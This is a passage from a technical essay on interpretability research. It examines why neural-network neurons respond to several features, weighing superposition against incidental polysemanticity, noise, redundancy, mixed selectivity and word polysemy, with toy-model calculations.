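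These numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is, because with thousands of latents even a modest one can be many standard deviations from zero. For rare features, the correlation measure that Li and colleagues used is also much better at detecting pairs that tend to appear together than pairs that tend not to. If two latents each appear in 1% of blocks, the correlation is 1 when they always appear together but only about −0.01 when they never do.

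A more basic difficulty is that interference occurs on individual tokens, whereas a block of 256 tokens is several paragraphs long. Latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" may often appear in the same block without ever being active on the same token. Their overlap would then cause little interference, and they could rarely help reconstruct each other. The bag-of-words experiments have the same limitation, since their blocks contain 20 lines or paragraphs. The findings of Li and colleagues are compatible with features that share a topic but are rarely active on the same token.

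Later work does not settle the question. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two dictionaries for GPT-2, an older language model. It reports that among pairs of latents whose directions had a similarity above 0.5 (1 means identical), direction similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in how similar their activity was. But each pair had one latent from each dictionary, so many of the closest pairs are probably the same feature found twice.

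Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied joint activity in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2b and found that most latents were independent. Only a small fraction formed clusters that co-occurred more than expected by chance. Larger dictionaries had less co-occurrence and smaller clusters. If most features are like these latents, most pairs have too little correlation for constructive interference to help much, although weak correlations with many features could still add up.

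The dictionaries themselves can distort both measurements. *Broken Latents* describes a toy case with perpendicular true features, one of which, the "child", is active only when another, the "parent", is active too. The autoencoder learned a latent for the parent that switched off whenever the child was present, so the two latents were never active together even though the features often are. If the child's latent has to reconstruct both features by itself, its direction must combine the two feature directions. If those have equal length, the combined direction would have a similarity of about 0.71 to the parent's, although the true directions are perpendicular.

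The training method can also do the opposite and separate features that appear together. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) used a dictionary for images in which each concept had its own group of directions. Directions in the same group were active together more often than directions from different groups, yet they were nearly perpendicular, with an average similarity of −0.056. The paper attributes this to the training, which always allowed directions within a group to be active together and so encouraged them to capture different aspects of the concept.

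Features can even have similar directions without being correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no two cities were correlated. Neighbouring cities still ended up with similar representations in the dimensions that mattered for the task, because the network had learned their coordinates. Similar directions in a language model may likewise reflect what the model computes with its features, not how often they occur together.

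### Shared directions and shared neurons

These results all concern directions, mostly in layers whose individual units have no special role. The toy models and bag-of-words models have linear hidden units, and Li and colleagues studied the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. Rotating all the directions together changes neither their overlaps nor the sum of squared weights. Weight decay can therefore explain why "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, but not which units those directions involve.

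If two feature directions in a layer of neurons have a positive dot product, both must contribute to at least one neuron with the same sign, since otherwise every product in the sum would be zero or negative. So correlated features must share neurons if their directions overlap positively in such a layer. These experiments do not show that correlated features overlap this way in a layer of neurons.

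The results for directions may not fully carry over to neurons, because projection onto principal components usually needs negative overlaps as well as positive ones, as when some months count against "Christmas". Features that can only add to neurons' activations cannot have negative overlaps, although a later layer can use negative weights. Networks may also avoid this constraint. Elhage and colleagues found that when they gave a ReLU hidden layer biases, the model made them positive and kept the neurons in the range where they behave linearly. The layer then resembles one without special neurons, so the results for directions apply more directly, but we can learn little about individual neurons from them.

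Polysemantic neurons are defined as those that respond to *unrelated* things, so collecting them excludes many of the cases in which co-occurring features share a neuron. Constructive interference would mostly produce neurons that respond to related things, because features that often occur together tend to be related. Someone who finds a neuron that responds to "December" and "Christmas", for example, will probably describe it as a Christmas-season neuron and count it as monosemantic.

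A neuron can also combine features that often appear together with features that rarely do. The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 may be an example, since it mixes two cat features with car fronts. We might expect this if correlated features formed clusters, and clusters that seldom co-occur shared neurons. Averaging co-occurrence over all pairs of the neuron's features would hide this pattern.

### Can the theory still be wrong?

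If superposition can both separate and group co-occurring features, it might seem compatible with any result. In a related objection, Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that superposition alone does not explain why the days of the week form a circle in the right order. Scherlis, who also worked on the capacity model, agrees. He reads the hypothesis as implying that directions overlap only for lack of space, so the overlaps should carry no meaning, but related features lie close together.

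Prieto and colleagues reasonably explain some of these cases. In their Wikipedia data, January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and principal component analysis of the month data gives a circle. The trained model arranged the months in the same circle, even though it had a ReLU. We should therefore expect superposition to produce meaningful overlaps when features are correlated. These overlaps contradict only the version of superposition in which all overlap is noise. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), for example, still uses that version and treats positive overlap as harmful interference.

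*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, where concepts overlap in a model because they are related. The distinction is useful, but "related" is too loose to predict whether concepts occur together. For example, heads and tails are closely related, but a single coin toss never produces both.

A testable version has to state when it expects each grouping. The experiments suggest four conditions.

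| Condition | Favours overlap between co-occurring features | Favours separating them |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Few dimensions for the number of features | Enough dimensions for opposite pairs or separate directions |
| Weight decay | Strong | Weak or absent |
| Sparsity | Features are often active | Features are rarely active |
| Covariance | A few patterns explain most of the variation | Variation is spread over many patterns |

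The theory makes a definite prediction when all four conditions favor the same outcome. A narrow layer with strong weight decay and common features that follow a few shared patterns should give co-occurring features similar directions. If it gave them opposite directions, that would count against both the original account and the revised one. In a wide layer with no weight decay and sparse features, clusters of correlated features would also count against the theory. When the conditions conflict, the theory does not yet predict an outcome, and Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete account of when each mechanism dominates.

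The easiest way to test these predictions is to change the conditions. For example, one could shuffle which blocks of Wikipedia text each word appears in, independently for each word. This would preserve the words' frequencies but destroy their correlations, so the clusters should disappear. If they remained, co-occurrence did not produce them.

Existing language models are harder to use as a test. Researchers can look up an open model's width and weight decay, but they don't know how many features a layer represents or how those features covary. Sparse autoencoders give only a distorted estimate of both. As a result, researchers who have already seen a grouping can usually find assumptions under which superposition would have predicted it.

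## Mixed neurons produced by initialization and training

In the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because the layer has fewer neurons than features. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Incidental polysemanticity* that polysemantic neurons can appear even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

Before training, a network's weights are random, so one neuron will respond slightly more strongly to dogs than the others do. Training amplifies this difference until the neuron represents dogs. If the same neuron also happened to have the strongest initial response to airplanes, it may end up representing both. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity because it depends on the random starting weights.

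### A model with enough units

Their model resembles the small autoencoders of Elhage and colleagues. It has n features and m hidden units, with m at least as large as n. The hidden units are linear, so they can be negative. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ, a list of m weights that the model uses both to write the feature into the hidden layer and to read it back. A ReLU follows each readout, and there are no biases.

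The training data and the loss are unusual. Every input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. The loss also includes an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute activations of the hidden units. With only one feature active, those activations are simply that feature's weights. The loss is therefore

Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁ ]

The first term is the error in reading the active feature, and the second is leakage into absent features. In the third term, ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. No term covers two features that are active together, so the loss includes alternating interference but not simultaneous interference.

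As a result, giving each feature its own unit works as well as having two features share a unit, one with a weight near 1 and the other with a weight near −1, as in the earlier two-feature example.

### How one weight wins

Apart from constant factors, gradient descent changes the weights of feature i at the rate

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ) wⱼ − λ sign(wᵢ)

Lecomte and colleagues describe these terms as three forces. Feature benefit lengthens the direction until its length is 1. Interference pushes apart directions that overlap positively. Regularization, which comes from the L1 penalty, moves every nonzero weight towards zero at the same speed.

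Interference is weak at first if there are many more units than features, so we can start with the other two forces. Feature benefit makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while regularization subtracts a constant amount. A weight therefore grows only if its absolute value is above

θ = λ / (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)

For example, if λ is 0.01 and the squared length is 0.9, the threshold is 0.1. A weight of 0.3 grows, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks to zero.

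The threshold θ rises during training. The length of wᵢ soon settles where feature benefit and regularization nearly balance, and θ is then about ‖wᵢ‖² / ‖wᵢ‖₁, an average of the absolute weights in which larger weights count for more. Weights below this average shrink to zero, which raises the average of those that remain, until only one weight is left. Because the two forces also widen the gaps between weights, the remaining weight is the one that was largest at the start.

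According to *Incidental polysemanticity*, this takes time on the order of 1/λ. Without interference, a weaker penalty slows the process but still leaves a single weight.

### Counting collisions

A collision happens when two features have their largest weights on the same unit. If the weights have the same sign, each feature leaks into the other's readout. Training then pushes both weights to shrink, and one or both drop to zero. Lecomte and colleagues call this a malign collision. If the signs are opposite, the collision is benign because the ReLU removes the leakage, so both features can stay on the unit.

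There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. Each pair has its largest weights on the same unit with probability 1/m, and the signs are opposite half the time. The expected number of polysemantic units is therefore

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m

For 256 features, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Hidden units | Expected polysemantic units | Share of features on a shared unit |
|---|---|---|
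| 256 | 64 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12.5% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 3% |
| 16,384 | 1 | 0.8% |

Lecomte and colleagues trained models with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 hidden units. The number of polysemantic units followed the predicted trend, and they describe the constant of 1/4 as fairly accurate.

The formula's accuracy at the narrow end of this range is a little surprising, because three or more features often collide on one unit there. If one feature survived each malign collision and the others disappeared, 256 units would contain only about 40 benign pairs. If the losing features instead moved to other units at random until no two features shared both a unit and a sign, the expected number of pairs would be n(n − 1)/(4m − 2), which is again about 64. The good fit suggests that most losing features do move to another unit.

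Adding neurons removes this kind of polysemanticity only slowly. A layer with as many neurons as features can represent every feature without superposition, but with n features, the expected number of chance pairs falls to about one only when the number of neurons reaches n²/4. For 10,000 features, that would take 25 million neurons.

Lecomte and colleagues suggest splitting polysemantic neurons instead, by duplicating each neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training. They hope each copy will take over one feature. In their toy model this should work only about half the time, because the noise would determine which copy each feature settles on, and both features could settle on the same one.

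### Penalties and noise

Few networks are trained with an L1 penalty on their activations, as the post concedes. When a reader asked in the discussion why the model needed one, Lecomte replied that without it, every hidden unit would have nonzero weights for every feature, and one could rotate the whole layer without changing the loss. The penalty gives the layer a privileged basis.

In a later workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte et al. name noise in the neurons as a second cause of incidental polysemanticity. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that training with noise acts like adding three terms to the loss, which lead neurons to fire sparsely and specialize. This may explain the effect. If noise concentrates each feature on a few neurons, two features can again land on the same neuron by chance.

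When the hidden units are linear, the type of noise determines whether it can favour placing features on single units. Independent Gaussian noise of equal strength on every unit cannot do this by itself, because its distribution stays the same after any rotation of the layer. Other noise can break this symmetry. For example, if every unit receives either +σ or −σ, the readout of a feature on one unit has different noise from that of a feature spread over several.

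In a model without biases, noise can even make sharing a unit better than having a separate one. Suppose each hidden unit receives noise of +0.1 or −0.1, and again only one feature is active. An absent feature with its own unit has a readout of 0.1 half the time and zero otherwise, so its average squared error is 0.005. If it instead shares the active feature's unit with the opposite sign, its readout before the ReLU is −1.1 or −0.9, so its error is zero. Polysemantic units would then lower the loss slightly, and chance would not fully explain them. A negative bias on each readout could remove most of this advantage.

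### When features occur together

The most serious objection to *Incidental polysemanticity* is that two features never appear in the same training input, so a benign collision does not increase the loss. A reader raised this in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong and proposed activating each feature independently with some probability that is not too small, as Elhage and colleagues did. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would then fall sharply, probably to zero if features were active often enough and training ran for long enough.

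Lecomte agreed that the result depends on this assumption but thought it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. He expected the winner-take-all process to dominate most of the time, and agreed that someone should test this. The reader found that plausible but still wanted a model with an adjustable rate of co-occurrence.

Both are partly right. When a spare unit is available, two features that ever occur together are better kept in separate units. In the two-feature calculation, sharing a unit gave an expected error of twice the rate at which the features occur together, while separate units gave no error. The best solution therefore never puts two features that occur together in the same unit. But training may not find it, because the L1 penalty also makes it harder to separate features that already share a unit.

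A simplified calculation shows how this depends on co-occurrence. Suppose A and B share a unit with opposite signs, and B also has a small weight s on a free unit. We hold A fixed and keep B's length at 1. Inputs with only one of the features cause no error, but when both are active, each readout is too low by √(1 − s²). Increasing s reduces this error, while the L1 penalty pushes s towards zero. B therefore moves to the free unit only if s starts above a threshold. With λ = 0.01, the threshold is roughly as follows.

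| How often A is present when B is | Weight B needs on the free unit |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.71 |
| 0.1% of the time | 0.60 |
| 1% of the time | 0.20 |
| 10% of the time | 0.02 |

If the features never occur together, B moves to the free unit only if its weight there is already larger than its weight on the shared unit. Co-occurrence makes moving much easier, but in this calculation a weight of exactly zero stays at zero however often A and B occur together. Co-occurrence would therefore have to separate the features before the penalty reduces their other weights to zero. Longer training might not separate them, contrary to the reader's prediction.

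Features that nearly always occur together can end up on the same unit for a different reason. If A and B are always active together, the model can give both the same weight, 0.71, on one unit. The unit's activation is then 1.41, and both readouts are correct. Two separate units would have a total activation of 2, so sharing reduces the L1 penalty. At λ = 0.01, this reduction outweighs the errors when one appears alone only if the features occur together more than about 99% of the time, and such features would hardly count as unrelated.

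*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) makes a more general argument of this kind for sparse autoencoders. Its theory includes the probability that two features are active together, which is the parameter the LessWrong reader wanted, though for a different kind of network. The paper concludes that latents become polysemantic when this probability is high, whether or not the features are positively correlated. Two independent features can often be active together if both are common.

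### An experiment with independent features

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) ran an experiment close to the one the reader asked for. They used 512 features, each active independently on one input in 64, so about eight were active at once. They compressed the features into 64 numbers with a fixed random projection, then trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover the original features, without an L1 penalty.

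Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with twice as many neurons as features, but the number of monosemantic neurons depended on how they trained them. With a low learning rate, many neurons were polysemantic. With the highest learning rate, 503 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron and another five had two. All these models reached the same loss. When the researchers initialized the neurons' biases near −1, nearly all features had monosemantic neurons at every learning rate they tried.

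Polysemantic neurons can therefore persist even when features occur together and the layer has spare neurons, which counts against the strong form of the reader's prediction. The equal losses also support the idea that the path of training can determine how polysemantic a layer becomes. In a second task, however, where the network had to compute absolute values, the more monosemantic models had a lower loss.

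But most of these neurons responded to most of the features, so they did not come from the pairwise collisions that Lecomte and colleagues describe. Even the most monosemantic models kept about 64 such neurons, as many as the input had dimensions, which together computed a linear adjustment to the output. Jermyn and colleagues could not explain what the polysemantic neurons did in the other models.

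Because all the features were independent, the experiment could not show whether training separates features that often occur together. A neuron that responds to nearly every feature also isn't selecting particular ones, so the pairs it mixes should occur together about as often as expected by chance. Incidental polysemanticity does not always produce neurons whose features occur together less often than that.

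### Signed units and ReLU neurons

Benign collisions depend on linear hidden units, whose sign shows which feature is present. If we put a ReLU on the hidden layer and leave the rest of the model unchanged, a feature whose only weight is negative is lost, and two features with positive weights on the same neuron become indistinguishable. Every collision would then cause errors, so the formula n²/4m would no longer apply.

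One reader suggested a demonstration with a nonlinear hidden layer and more neurons than features. Lecomte answered that the L1 penalty already gave the toy model a privileged basis, and that after training, all its weights were zero or close to 1 or −1. This shows that the polysemantic units did not merely result from a rotated layer, but it leaves the question open for ReLU neurons.

Collisions on a ReLU neuron could still be harmless if other neurons supply the context needed to tell the features apart, as in the scheme of Gurnee and colleagues for Python and romance features. Lecomte and colleagues mention this possibility and sketch a model of it in their working notes. The chance pairs that survive would then be the ones that context can distinguish.

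### How much chance decides

The argument from initialization requires that early differences between neurons persist. *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) found that early differences between latents persisted in sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Yang measured each latent's purity, meaning how consistently it responded to a single part of speech. Latents in the purest tenth after 5% of training ended with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for those in the least pure tenth and 0.22 by chance.

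The overall rank correlation between early and final purity was only 0.41, so much of the final outcome was still undecided at that point. Purity measured earlier, before the latents had begun to specialize, barely predicted final purity. Yang's results therefore support the idea that latents commit early, but do not show that the random starting weights determine the outcome. They also concern the latents of an autoencoder trained on a frozen model, whereas Lecomte and colleagues want to explain the neurons of the network itself.

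*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) applies statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with very many parts, to toy models with independent features. Its theory suggests that the share of features represented and the loss both fluctuate more near the transition between representing some features and representing all of them. Chance may therefore matter more near that transition. But one of its models has 10,000 features and a width of only 200, so the theory covers superposition when units are scarce and leaves open what happens when there are units to spare.

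### Two explanations for the same pattern

Random initialization and training can together produce the pattern that superposition predicts, even in a layer with enough neurons for all its features. Suppose initialization puts 1,000 random pairs of features on shared neurons, and the features in 50 of these pairs often occur together. If training separates 40 of those 50 pairs and no others, the features often occur together in 10 of the remaining 960 pairs, or about 1% instead of 5%. A researcher would then find that features on the same neuron occur together less often than random pairs of features do.

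Mixing of features that occur together could be even rarer when neurons are not scarce. If a layer has too few neurons, features must share them or be dropped, so in the calculation for two equally important features, sharing is worthwhile until one accompanies the other half the time. With spare neurons, each feature can have its own, and any co-occurrence counts against sharing. If training could find the best solution in both cases, the layer with spare neurons would have fewer mixed pairs that occur together. A low joint rate is therefore poor evidence that the layer ran out of neurons.

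The accounts differ more in their predictions about repeated training, since random starting weights should put different features together each time. *Signal in the Noise* reports that two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, share patterns of interference between unrelated features, and that interventions based on these patterns also affect other models. Independent chance pairings would rarely match like this. However, the study identified features with sparse autoencoders and selected pairs that interfere, which may not be pairs that share a neuron. Some polysemantic neurons could therefore still arise by chance, even if the shared patterns did not.

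## Other reasons a neuron can seem to mix unrelated features

Polysemantic neurons can arise in a layer with neurons to spare for reasons other than chance pairings. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list two more alternatives to superposition. Features may not line up with neurons, and a network may spread features over several neurons to protect against noise. A neuron can also look more mixed than it is because of how researchers describe its inputs. These explanations predict different rates at which a neuron's features occur together, but several predict the same pattern as superposition.

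### Perpendicular features that miss the neurons

The earlier example of a 45-degree rotation used linear units. To try it with two ReLU neurons, we can give features A and B the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) and add a bias of 1 to each neuron, which keeps every activation positive.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| B only | 0.29 | 1.71 |
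| Both | 1 | 2.41 |

Neuron 2 responds equally to A and B, so it looks polysemantic. But as with linear units, the layer compresses nothing, and we can recover both features exactly by subtracting the biases and rotating back. Since there is no reason to keep co-occurring features apart, the features that such a layer mixes should occur together about as often as random pairs do.

In this example, however, the ReLU never sets anything to zero, so the layer computes nothing that a weighted sum could not. If we remove the biases, the ReLU does affect the output. A alone gives (0.71, 0.71), B alone gives (0, 0.71), and both together give (0, 1.41). We can calculate A as 1.41 times neuron 1, and B as 1.41 times the amount by which neuron 2 exceeds neuron 1. These formulas work when only one feature is present, but when both are, they give 0 for A and 2 for B.

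Neurons could mix features that rarely occur together even in a layer with enough neurons for every feature. Suppose two features are spread across the same two neurons, and this causes errors only on inputs that contain both. If such inputs are rare, training has little reason to give each feature its own neuron, and other influences, such as noise in the gradients, could easily outweigh that pressure. Features that often occur together would get their own neurons, so the remaining polysemantic neurons would mix features that seldom do. Superposition would produce the same pattern, but in a layer with more features than neurons.

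*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes polysemanticity to the freedom to choose coordinates, for example by rotating them. Nonlinearities only partly limit this freedom. If the coordinates were entirely arbitrary, a neuron would predict features no better than a random mixture of neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a layer's features are arbitrarily rotated relative to its neurons, using two-word phrases such as "social security". For each phrase, they chose the 100 neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without it, and trained a classifier on each neuron separately. They did the same with random mixtures of the layer's neurons. The best 50 neurons predicted the phrases better than the best 50 mixtures. This rules out a completely arbitrary rotation, but the features could still be partly rotated.

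They also argue that there are too many features for rotation alone to explain polysemantic neurons, because a rotated layer can't represent more features than it has neurons. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and can probably recognize more people's names than that, and recognizing each full name requires combining several tokens. This argument is plausible, but it relies on an estimate of what the model must represent rather than a count of features anyone has found.

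Shi and colleagues cite Bolukbasi et al. (2021), who examined the inputs that most strongly activate neurons and random directions, and found coherent patterns about as often for both. So a neuron can seem meaningful to an observer without being a natural unit of the network.

### Codes without fixed directions

Rotation still gives every feature a direction, but a network could also represent a feature without a fixed direction. Suppose neuron 1 is active when A is present, and neuron 2 is active when exactly one of A and B is present. A later layer can recover B, because B is present whenever exactly one of the two neurons is active. But B has no fixed direction, because it switches neuron 2 on when A is absent and off when A is present.

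Neuron 2 responds to A alone and to B alone, but never to both together. If we looked only at the inputs that activate it, we would conclude that A and B never occur together, even if they often do. To avoid this mistake, we have to measure how often features occur together across all inputs, including those that don't activate the neuron.

Some evidence suggests that real networks use nonlinear codes. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, scaled the activations of one layer of InceptionV1 and found that this changed what later layers represented. If the strength of a feature's activation indicated only the feature's intensity, scaling should have changed only the intensities. The result may not apply to current language models, which normalize the size of their activations before each layer. Since linear classifiers can read many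 features from language models, nonlinear codes probably explain only a minority of polysemantic neurons.

A more extreme possibility is a code like the four-neuron one for coloured shapes. If we number the 16 objects from 0 to 15 and use each number's binary digits as that object's pattern, each neuron responds to eight objects that share only a digit. With 20 neurons, the layer could distinguish more than a million objects. Olah counts such codes as superposition, but one could also say that the layer represents objects by patterns rather than by separate features.

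This code works only if one object is present at a time. Object 3 has the pattern 0011 and object 5 has 0101. If both are present and each switches on its own neurons, the result is 0111, the pattern for object 7. Neurons in such a code would therefore mix objects that never occur together. The versions that appear in mathematical proofs often need weights more precise than computers normally store, so training seems unlikely to produce them. Simpler versions are more plausible where a network has to memorize a lot of arbitrary data.

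### One word with two meanings

A neuron in a language model may seem to mix unrelated concepts because it responds to a word with more than one meaning. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "bank" may be active in sentences about lenders and in sentences about riversides. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) investigates how much of the apparent mixing comes from shared word forms.

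They selected 407 nouns and verbs, each with at least two clearly different meanings, from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled each word's meaning. They then compared neuron activations at these words in four kinds of sentence pairs, illustrated here with "bank".

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (lender) | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (river) |
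| Different word | "bank" (river) and "shore" | "bank" (lender) and "church" |

In all nine models, ranging from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations overlapped more when the same word had different meanings than when different words had the same meaning. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. The consistency across sizes suggests that the effect is not limited to small models, though the newest models tested date from 2023.

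To measure the size of the effect, Ait Hou and Hwa divide the difference between these two similarities by the difference between the top-left and bottom-right cases. If word form adds F to the similarity and meaning adds M, this ratio is (F − M)/(F + M). In GPT-2 it falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so word form's share of F + M falls from about 87% to 65%.

Much of this effect may come directly from the input. In GPT-2's word embeddings, before the first layer, the ratio is already 0.71. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the neurons amplify the effect, but GPT-2's neurons exceed this baseline only slightly, and only in the first layer. In BERT and ELECTRA, even the first layer is below the baseline. A simpler interpretation is that word form enters with the embedding and meaning gradually becomes more important in later layers.

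Ait Hou and Hwa looked at neurons that a standard score flagged as polysemantic, and report that about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word form. But their correction for word form reclassified only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2's middle layer, and 10.4% on average across layers.

These figures are compatible because one counts pairs of inputs and the other counts neurons. Suppose a neuron is active in six sentences with "bank" and two with "church". These eight sentences form 28 pairs. Fifteen pairs share "bank" and one shares "church", so 16 of the 28, or 57%, share a word form. The neuron still responds to two unrelated words, so it should still be classified as polysemantic.

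The 57% also comes from a test of only ambiguous words, so it isn't direct evidence about ordinary text. The correction is deliberately cautious. It changes the score only for the 50 neurons that most reliably detect each word, about 1.6% of the layer, and Ait Hou and Hwa describe the result as a lower bound. The proportion of polysemantic neurons that are really word detectors could be higher, but we can't tell from the 57% how much higher.

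Their evidence about what individual units detect is also weaker than it first appears. They report that 18 to 36% of active latents in sparse autoencoders fail to distinguish a word's two meanings, and they interpret these latents as responding to word form. But a latent can fail to distinguish the meanings of "bank" without being a detector of "bank". One of their examples has similar activity for both meanings of 232 different words and is active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can hardly be detecting a particular word.

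But when a neuron is a word detector, it can produce nearly the same pattern that superposition predicts. A single occurrence of "bank" almost never means both a lender and a riverside, and a text about one seldom discusses the other. If we list the two meanings as separate features, the neuron will seem to mix features that rarely occur together, although it responds to just one word. This confound is specific to language, so it cannot explain the neuron that responds to cats and cars.

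### Mixing as protection against noise

Some networks are trained with dropout, a common source of noise that sets a random fraction of neurons to zero at each step. If only one neuron represents a feature, dropout sometimes erases that feature completely. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) argues that polysemantic neurons can provide the redundancy needed to recover lost information.

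For example, suppose neuron 1 represents feature A, neuron 2 represents feature B, and neuron 3 represents A + B. If any one neuron fails and the next layer can tell which, the other two are enough to recover both features. If neuron 1 fails, the next layer can subtract neuron 2 from neuron 3 to get A. With monosemantic neurons, the same protection would take four neurons, two for each feature. Neuron 3 is polysemantic even though the layer has more neurons than features.

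Redundancy becomes more valuable in deep networks. Marshall and Kirchner calculate that if each layer loses a fraction D of its neurons, a code without error correction retains about (1 − D)ᴺ of its capacity after N layers, while one with error correction can retain about 1 − D. If D is 20%, the capacity left after ten layers is about 11% without error correction and can be about 80% with it.

Their experiments show that training can produce redundant codes. A deep network trained with dropout on a simple task learned to preserve information about its input through many layers. In an image autoencoder, more dropout generally concentrated the activation variance into fewer principal components, which indicates greater redundancy. The variance was less concentrated in the language model GPT-2 XL, so redundancy may be a less important cause of its polysemantic neurons.

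However, the concentration of variation is weak evidence about individual neurons. Rotating a layer's activations changes which neurons respond to which features but leaves the variation along each principal component unchanged. A layer with two monosemantic copies of every neuron therefore gives the same result as a rotated version in which the neurons are polysemantic. These measurements support the claim that networks learn redundancy, but not the claim that they achieve it by mixing features.

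Marshall and Kirchner's theory describes how much redundancy a code has but doesn't predict which features share neurons. In the three-neuron example, neuron 3 activates at 2 when both features are present, so no error results when they occur together. If this kind of coding were the main reason for mixing, we would expect features on the same neuron to occur together about as often as random pairs.

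### Mixing shaped by the task

A network may also need neurons that combine features because its task depends on the combination. Neuroscientists call a neuron's response to combinations of task variables "mixed selectivity". As Shi and colleagues recount, Rigotti et al. (2013) showed that nonlinear mixing lets a linear classifier make more distinctions.

A weighted sum of two features, A and B, followed by a single threshold cannot detect when exactly one of them is present. If we add a neuron that is active only when both are present, the sum A + B − 2 × (both) gives the right answer. This mixed neuron is useful only if A and B sometimes occur together, so we should expect neurons like it to combine features that sometimes co-occur.

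Multiplication gives a similar result. A network can compute xy from squares, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. If x is 3 and y is 2, this is (25 − 1)/4 = 6. Neurons that approximate the two squares respond to both x and y, so they would look polysemantic to anyone who varied one number at a time. But nothing is in superposition, because there are only two quantities. Both quantities are also present in every input.

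Such mixing makes it harder to read the original quantities separately. Shi and colleagues describe theoretical work by Orhan and Ma (2015) in which mixing two stimuli made estimates of each less accurate. Orhan and Ma suggest mixing may suit tasks that require a function of the stimuli rather than the stimuli themselves.

Mixing can also arise because it makes learning faster. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) studied ReLU networks that had to predict an item's properties, given the item and a context. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one. The networks had plenty of neurons, so some could have specialized in a single context.

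Every group of neurons was active in more than one context. With three contexts, one group was always active, and three others were each active in two. Each group also produced errors in some outputs, which the other groups corrected. In tests with four and five contexts, each context-dependent group was active in all contexts but one.

Jarvis and colleagues explain this by comparing learning speeds. A group of neurons learns faster when its inputs are more strongly correlated with the correct outputs, across the examples on which the group is active. In this task, being active in more contexts strengthens that correlation, so shared groups reduce the error before specialized ones can. Jarvis and colleagues used proofs to rule out most alternatives and simulations to compare the last two. The explanation fits these small, highly structured tasks very well, but we don't know how much it applies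 to networks trained on ordinary text or images.

The network received only one context at a time, so a neuron active in two contexts mixed features that never occurred together. This again matches the pattern that superposition predicts, although the network had no shortage of neurons. But all pairs of contexts were exclusive, so training did not select exclusive pairs over others. The same neurons also received information about items. Each item appeared equally often in every context, so items and contexts occurred together exactly as often as chance predicts.

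When there are three contexts, we could describe a neuron that responds only to contexts 1 and 2 more simply as detecting a single feature, the absence of context 3.

### Triggers that share a meaning

A neuron may respond to things that look very different but belong together. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call such neurons multifaceted. Their example is an image classifier's "grocery store" neuron, which must respond to both rows of produce and storefronts. Earlier methods tried to find a single image that strongly activated a neuron, and the result was often a jumble of facets. Nguyen and colleagues instead generated a separate image for each type of input, with eight for the grocery store neuron.

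Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple way to look for polysemantic neurons in language models, which is to cluster the texts that activate a neuron. Several clusters suggest that the neuron is polysemantic, but they may be facets of one meaning. A neuron for cutlery would have clusters for knives, forks and spoons, whereas clusters for dice and poetry would seem unrelated. Gurnee and colleagues admit that this distinction is subjective.

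A neuron may seem to mix unrelated features because the observer has missed the connection between them. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* describes a neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Clock faces and combination locks both have a round dial with marks around the edge, so the neuron may be responding to one visual feature that they share. The birds have no obvious connection to the other two, but it is hard to show that none exists.

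Facets can occur together more or less often than chance. Knives, forks and spoons often appear on the same table, but rows of produce and storefronts should seldom appear in the same photograph, because one is inside a shop and the other is outside. The grocery store neuron responds to both because the training images of both have the same label. To a researcher who didn't know that it detected grocery stores, it would look like a polysemantic neuron that mixed features that rarely occur together.

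## Measuring co-occurrence against chance

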